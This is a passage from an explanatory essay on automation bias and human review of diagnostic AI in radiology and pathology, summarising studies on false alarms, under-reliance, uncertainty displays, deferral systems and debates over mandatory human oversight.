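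These comparisons do not show how the readers would have done without advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that comparison for people reading X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If those effects stayed the same, feedback would improve accuracy overall when the AI was right more than 26% of the time for the average reader, or 42% for a student. Automation bias can therefore cause new errors even when the advice helps overall. The calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine.

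### False alarms and shifted estimates

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used real errors made by a commercial program. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The program had raised a false alarm on half of the scans.

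Without the program, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the site of the false alarm in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program. But the program helped the least experienced group find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

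Kim and colleagues selected cases with false alarms, not cases in which the program had missed an aneurysm, so their results give little information about omissions. Omissions were the main problem with synthetic images in the mammography study.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI predictions. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

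The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. One common DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert followed the AI from the right side to the wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. So although the estimates became more accurate on average, slightly more of the changes that would affect a decision were harmful than helpful. Some of these changes could have happened without the AI, since experts' estimates also vary between readings.

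In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. If we ignore the model's constant, an expert who had correctly estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would move to about 29%, which is above the threshold. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4.

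In all these experiments, the readers could check the advice against real evidence or a description of it. With a recovered input, the error is in the evidence itself, so it is probably harder to find.

### When readers reject correct advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested dermatologists who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 82 of 569 cases. The improvements outnumbered the new errors, but accuracy rose very little.

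*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI system. They could see the first reader's marks and accept, remove or add to them. The table combines both kinds of first reading and counts each breast separately.

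| First reading | Total | Left unchanged | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 found |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 cleared |
| Cancer correctly marked | 316 | 303 | 13 dismissed |
| Correctly judged clear | 998 | 943 | 55 new false alarms |

Overall, the second readers removed 138 more false alarms than they added, but they detected a net of only seven more cancers, because they dismissed 13 that the first reader had found and the AI had marked. About 39% of the women in this study (85 of 220) had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the readers were probably more alert than usual.

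Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the researchers accounted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

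A general warning that some images are generated may have less effect than a warning about specific images. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026), 42 medical students and doctors learned halfway through a test that the remaining X-rays would include generated ones. Unlike the screening radiologists, they did not know which images to doubt, and neither their accuracy nor their confidence changed significantly.

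### Whether showing uncertainty helps

A system can also show how uncertain it is, for example by listing several possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial that compared conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets. This comparison does not show that a set is better than a single answer with a probability.

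In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Dongping Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that on easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with the model's top answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped with images unlike those in the training data, especially when the sets were small.

Hullman and colleagues point out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. One doctor might use it to rule out everything outside the set, while another might take a large set as a reason to ignore the model.

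Showing people a model's uncertainty does not always improve their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the final decisions more accurate. They suggest that to decide more accurately, people also need knowledge that the model lacks.

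Suppose a system is right in 90% of the cases it marks as confident and 55% of those it marks as doubtful, with 50 cases of each kind. A doctor who always follows it is right in 72.5% of cases. If the doctor learns to ignore it in doubtful cases but is right in only 55% of them without it, the doctor's trust is better placed but accuracy is still 72.5%. If the doctor can order a test that raises accuracy in doubtful cases to 95%, overall accuracy rises to 92.5%.

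Junior residents in the breast study rated their confidence in the wrong estimates lower than in the correct ones (a median of 3 out of 5, against 4), yet many still followed the wrong ones. The estimates were percentages, so an exact-looking probability can mislead when it is wrong.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor check. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), doctors and students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI system. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that when residents changed their confidence but not their rating, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

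### Systems that divide the work

Deferral systems decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to a doctor. Dvijotham and colleagues tested one on past cases in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023). On UK breast screening cases, the system produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

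AI has also reduced workload in live trials. Sossavi and colleagues summarise MASAI, a randomised trial in which AI risk scores helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. This roughly halved the reading workload without increasing recalls. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced the second of two readers. Cancer detection did not fall, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, which offset some of the saved work.

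The saving depends on which errors the system makes. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026) estimated that software could have cleared 489 of 990 CT scans, a 49% reduction in workload. The software missed or underrated 29 scans that the study had classed as needing attention, a false-negative rate of 14%. None of the lung cancers treated during the study was among them, and newer criteria would have classed all 29 as negative.

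In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three programs detected at least as many suspected cancers as human first readers. But they produced between 650 and 1,470 false positives per 10,000 examinations, compared with 20 for the human readers, and someone would have to review the extra findings.

All these systems read real images. No test covered deciding whether to refer a patient because an input was missing or generated, so the systems' error rates and workload savings may not apply to such cases.

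### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory human review argue that a person can notice facts outside the record, stop a system that is clearly failing and answer to the patient for the decision. The breast screening study gives them some support, since the second readers cleared almost half of the false alarms.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift responsibility for its errors onto the reviewer. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

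In the aneurysm study, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether human readers and AI reliably catch each other's errors.

One reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to protect the dignity of those affected, to slow a process down or to take responsibility. They want lawmakers to be clear about the person's role and to design the whole system so that the person can perform it. A hospital could accept this and still meet Green's demand for evidence on whether reviewers catch errors.

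Green's criticism is especially strong for recovered inputs. If a generated scan omits a lesion and the other scans show no trace of it, the doctor reviewing them cannot find it. Requiring the doctor's signature would make them responsible for an error that nobody could have seen. A hospital can test its review process beforehand by giving doctors generated scans of patients who also have real ones and counting how many errors they catch.

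### What a useful review needs

The reviewer should see the measured inputs beside the recovered input, each clearly labeled. The pathologists in the AQuA study might have noticed some missing nuclei if they could have compared the virtual stain with the original image. A reviewer who compares a generated contrast scan with the real scans can catch only the errors that conflict with the real ones.

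The doctor should also record a conclusion from the measured inputs before seeing the generated one, so that any later change is visible. If a doctor puts the chance of a high-grade tumour at 30% from the real scans and at 90% after seeing the generated scan, someone should ask why, because the generated scan contains no new measurement. The doctor may have noticed something in the real scans that was easy to overlook, or may have mistaken the generated scan for independent evidence.

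A first reading does not remove the AI's influence, as the tumour-cell experiment showed, and some doctors will stick to a wrong first answer. When the doctor and the AI disagree, the case should therefore go to another source of information, such as a second independent reader. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), a study of bleeding in the brain, AI flagged 24 cases that the first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist found 16 of them.

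Review also takes time, which hospitals may be tempted to cut. In the aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. A hospital that used all the time saved for more scans could schedule about 32% more, but reviewers would have no extra time to check doubtful findings.

The reviewer needs the authority to order the real test, or to postpone the decision if the test is worth the delay. A doctor who can only accept or reject a generated scan cannot find out what the real one would have shown. The hospital should also make clear that doctors may overrule the system if they record their reasons.

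Finally, the hospital needs a log of the recovered input, the first reading, the final decision and what a biopsy, real scan or follow-up later showed. Individual doctors may not learn enough from experience, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The hospital should therefore analyse the log across many patients and restrict the system's use if errors accumulate.

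If the log includes only cases that someone questioned, it will miss omissions, so the hospital also has to follow up a random sample of clear results. In the earlier mammography calculation, 1.5% of women with a clear real image had a lesion, compared with 3.3% of those with a clear synthetic image. Among 300 women, that is about 5 lesions against 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 2,000, it is about 30 against 66, enough to show that the synthetic images miss more lesions.
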